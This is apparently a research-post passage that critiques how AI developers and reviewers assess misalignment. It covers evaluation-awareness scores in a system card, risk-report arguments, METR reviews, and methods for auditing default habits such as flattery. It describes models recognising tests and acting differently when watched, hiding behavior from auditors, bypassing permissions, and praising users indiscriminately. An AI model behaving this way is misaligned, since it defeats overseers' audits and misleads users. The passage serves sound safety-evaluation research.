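Companies usually publish a system card with each model they release, reporting the results of its safety tests. The November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes a measurement of test awareness, which *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses in detail. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the tools' output connects the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

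cheema objects that the card gives little or no indication of how this awareness changes the model's behavior, or by how much. The remaining 57% of transcripts might seem to provide a comparison, but the model may have been less suspicious in those because the scenarios were more realistic or less tempting. Any difference in behavior could then come from the scenarios.

The score also includes the causal claim that awareness shaped a choice, and activation-reading tools did not help judge such claims in the CHIVE experiments. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the tools may find more sophisticated behaviors, like those in system cards, easier to analyze. But the 43% is better evidence that the model represented the situation as a test than that doing so changed its behavior.

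Karvonen and colleagues raise the same concern about case studies in system cards. A card may report that a model viewed bypassing its permissions as a legitimate strategy. This is reassuring only if the model would have stopped if it had thought the strategy was illegitimate, and reading its activations doesn't establish that. Most of these case studies also omit what an investigator would have concluded from the transcript alone, so readers generally can't tell how much the tools contributed.

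Anthropic's risk report addresses defaults more directly, because it distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which appears across a wide range of inputs, from context-dependent misalignment. Anthropic considers severe pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely". If that judgment is wrong, however, it thinks catastrophic harm is only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated, whereas such harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment is "likely to be mitigated". This difference makes sense, since monitoring a model for departures from its usual behavior hardly helps if the usual behavior is the problem.

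The report gives several arguments that pervasive misalignment is unlikely. One is that earlier, similar Anthropic models showed no sign of it. This is some evidence, because those models have been in use for longer and a severe problem would have had more time to cause visible harm. But because the models are similar, comparing them can't reveal a subtle trait they all share. Another argument is that when Anthropic deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the results were not subtle. This evidence comes from planted behaviors, so it has the limits that AuditBench's designers acknowledge.

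The report also relies on its own alignment assessment and lists ways its overall case could fail. Models might be better at hiding their behavior than Anthropic believes, their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly with scale, they might recognize tests more often, or some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find. The list has no separate entry for a pervasive trait that auditors see and consider normal.

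METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their review relatively lightweight and based it only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to alignment training or safeguards. They did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment.

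An argument from limited ability works whatever the model's default values are, so it provides no reassurance about those values, and it weakens with each more capable model. METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) relied partly on another kind of evidence. It agreed in March that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because the model had been in use for weeks without a major incident. Such a record is good evidence against frequent, dramatic failures, but much weaker evidence about a habit such as flattery, which could influence millions of conversations without producing anything people would call an incident.

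In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views. One reason is that these scientists come from a different environment and may see things differently. This could help them notice values that seem normal to everyone who works at an AI company.

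### Choosing a better reference

AuditBench tests tools for finding planted behaviors, so it provides little evidence about how to find defaults that a model has always had. We can still work out what different references would reveal. These made-up figures extend the example of the model that praises 90% of essay drafts:

| Reference | Drafts that get praise | Difference from the model |
|---|---|---|
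| The developer's previous model | 88% | 2 points |
| Another developer's model | 80% | 10 points |
| Experienced teachers | 40% | 50 points |
| A written rule to praise only good drafts | 30% | 60 points |

A written specification doesn't inherit any model's habits. Under Anthropic's constitution, for example, Claude should behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it, and auditors can check this even if every existing model fails. But a specification covers only what its writers thought of, which may not include the price of drugs or the length of a recipe. Someone also has to apply it. The 30% in the table depends on who decides which drafts are good. If a flattering model decides, the figure might rise to 85%, nearly eliminating the difference.

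Human baselines can reveal habits that all chat models share, but not habits that the models share with people. The baseline also depends on which people are asked. Teachers may praise fewer drafts than a model does because they are honest or because they are tired, and a developer may want an assistant that is more encouraging than either kind of teacher. A large difference from the human rate is therefore a reason to look into a habit, not proof that something is wrong with it.

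Using judges from several developers helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose two judges each overlook a habit 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will overlook it 9% of the time. If they overlook it in exactly the same cases, because both learned from similar text that such replies are normal, the figure stays at 30%. Auditors could estimate the overlap by giving both judges transcripts that people have already labeled.

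Auditors could also examine a random sample of ordinary conversations instead of scenarios designed to provoke bad behavior. A small sample is enough to find a common habit. If a habit appears in half of all replies, the chance that ten random replies all lack it is less than 1 in 1,000. Finding rare failures takes far more data. Anthropic's first search for the cybersecurity incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that contained a fourth case. After finding that case, the company widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

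That search first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. An auditor looking for defaults usually has no such sign to search for, and more transcripts won't help if the habit already appears in the ones they have and nobody recognizes it. Asking the judge what most of the replies have in common may work better than asking which ones are strangest. Many of the answers would be trivial, such as that the replies are in English, but they might also include the praise, and a person could then decide whether it belongs there.

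Inspecting features that are active in every conversation could add information about the mechanism. AuditBench included a tool based on sparse autoencoders that provided little benefit overall, but it didn't test this idea because it showed the agent the strongest features at selected tokens without singling out those that were active throughout. Its autoencoder was also a public release for the original Llama, so it may have had no features for some of the planted behaviors and might be better suited to habits that Llama already had.

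An always-active feature is worth investigating, but it doesn't explain a habit by itself, since most such features probably help with grammar or formatting. To find out whether one sustains a habit, researchers would have to suppress it and see whether the habit weakens while the rest of the reply stays the same. The flattery planted in AuditBench would be a convenient test case, because auditors can already find it by chatting with the model and the researchers know how it got there.
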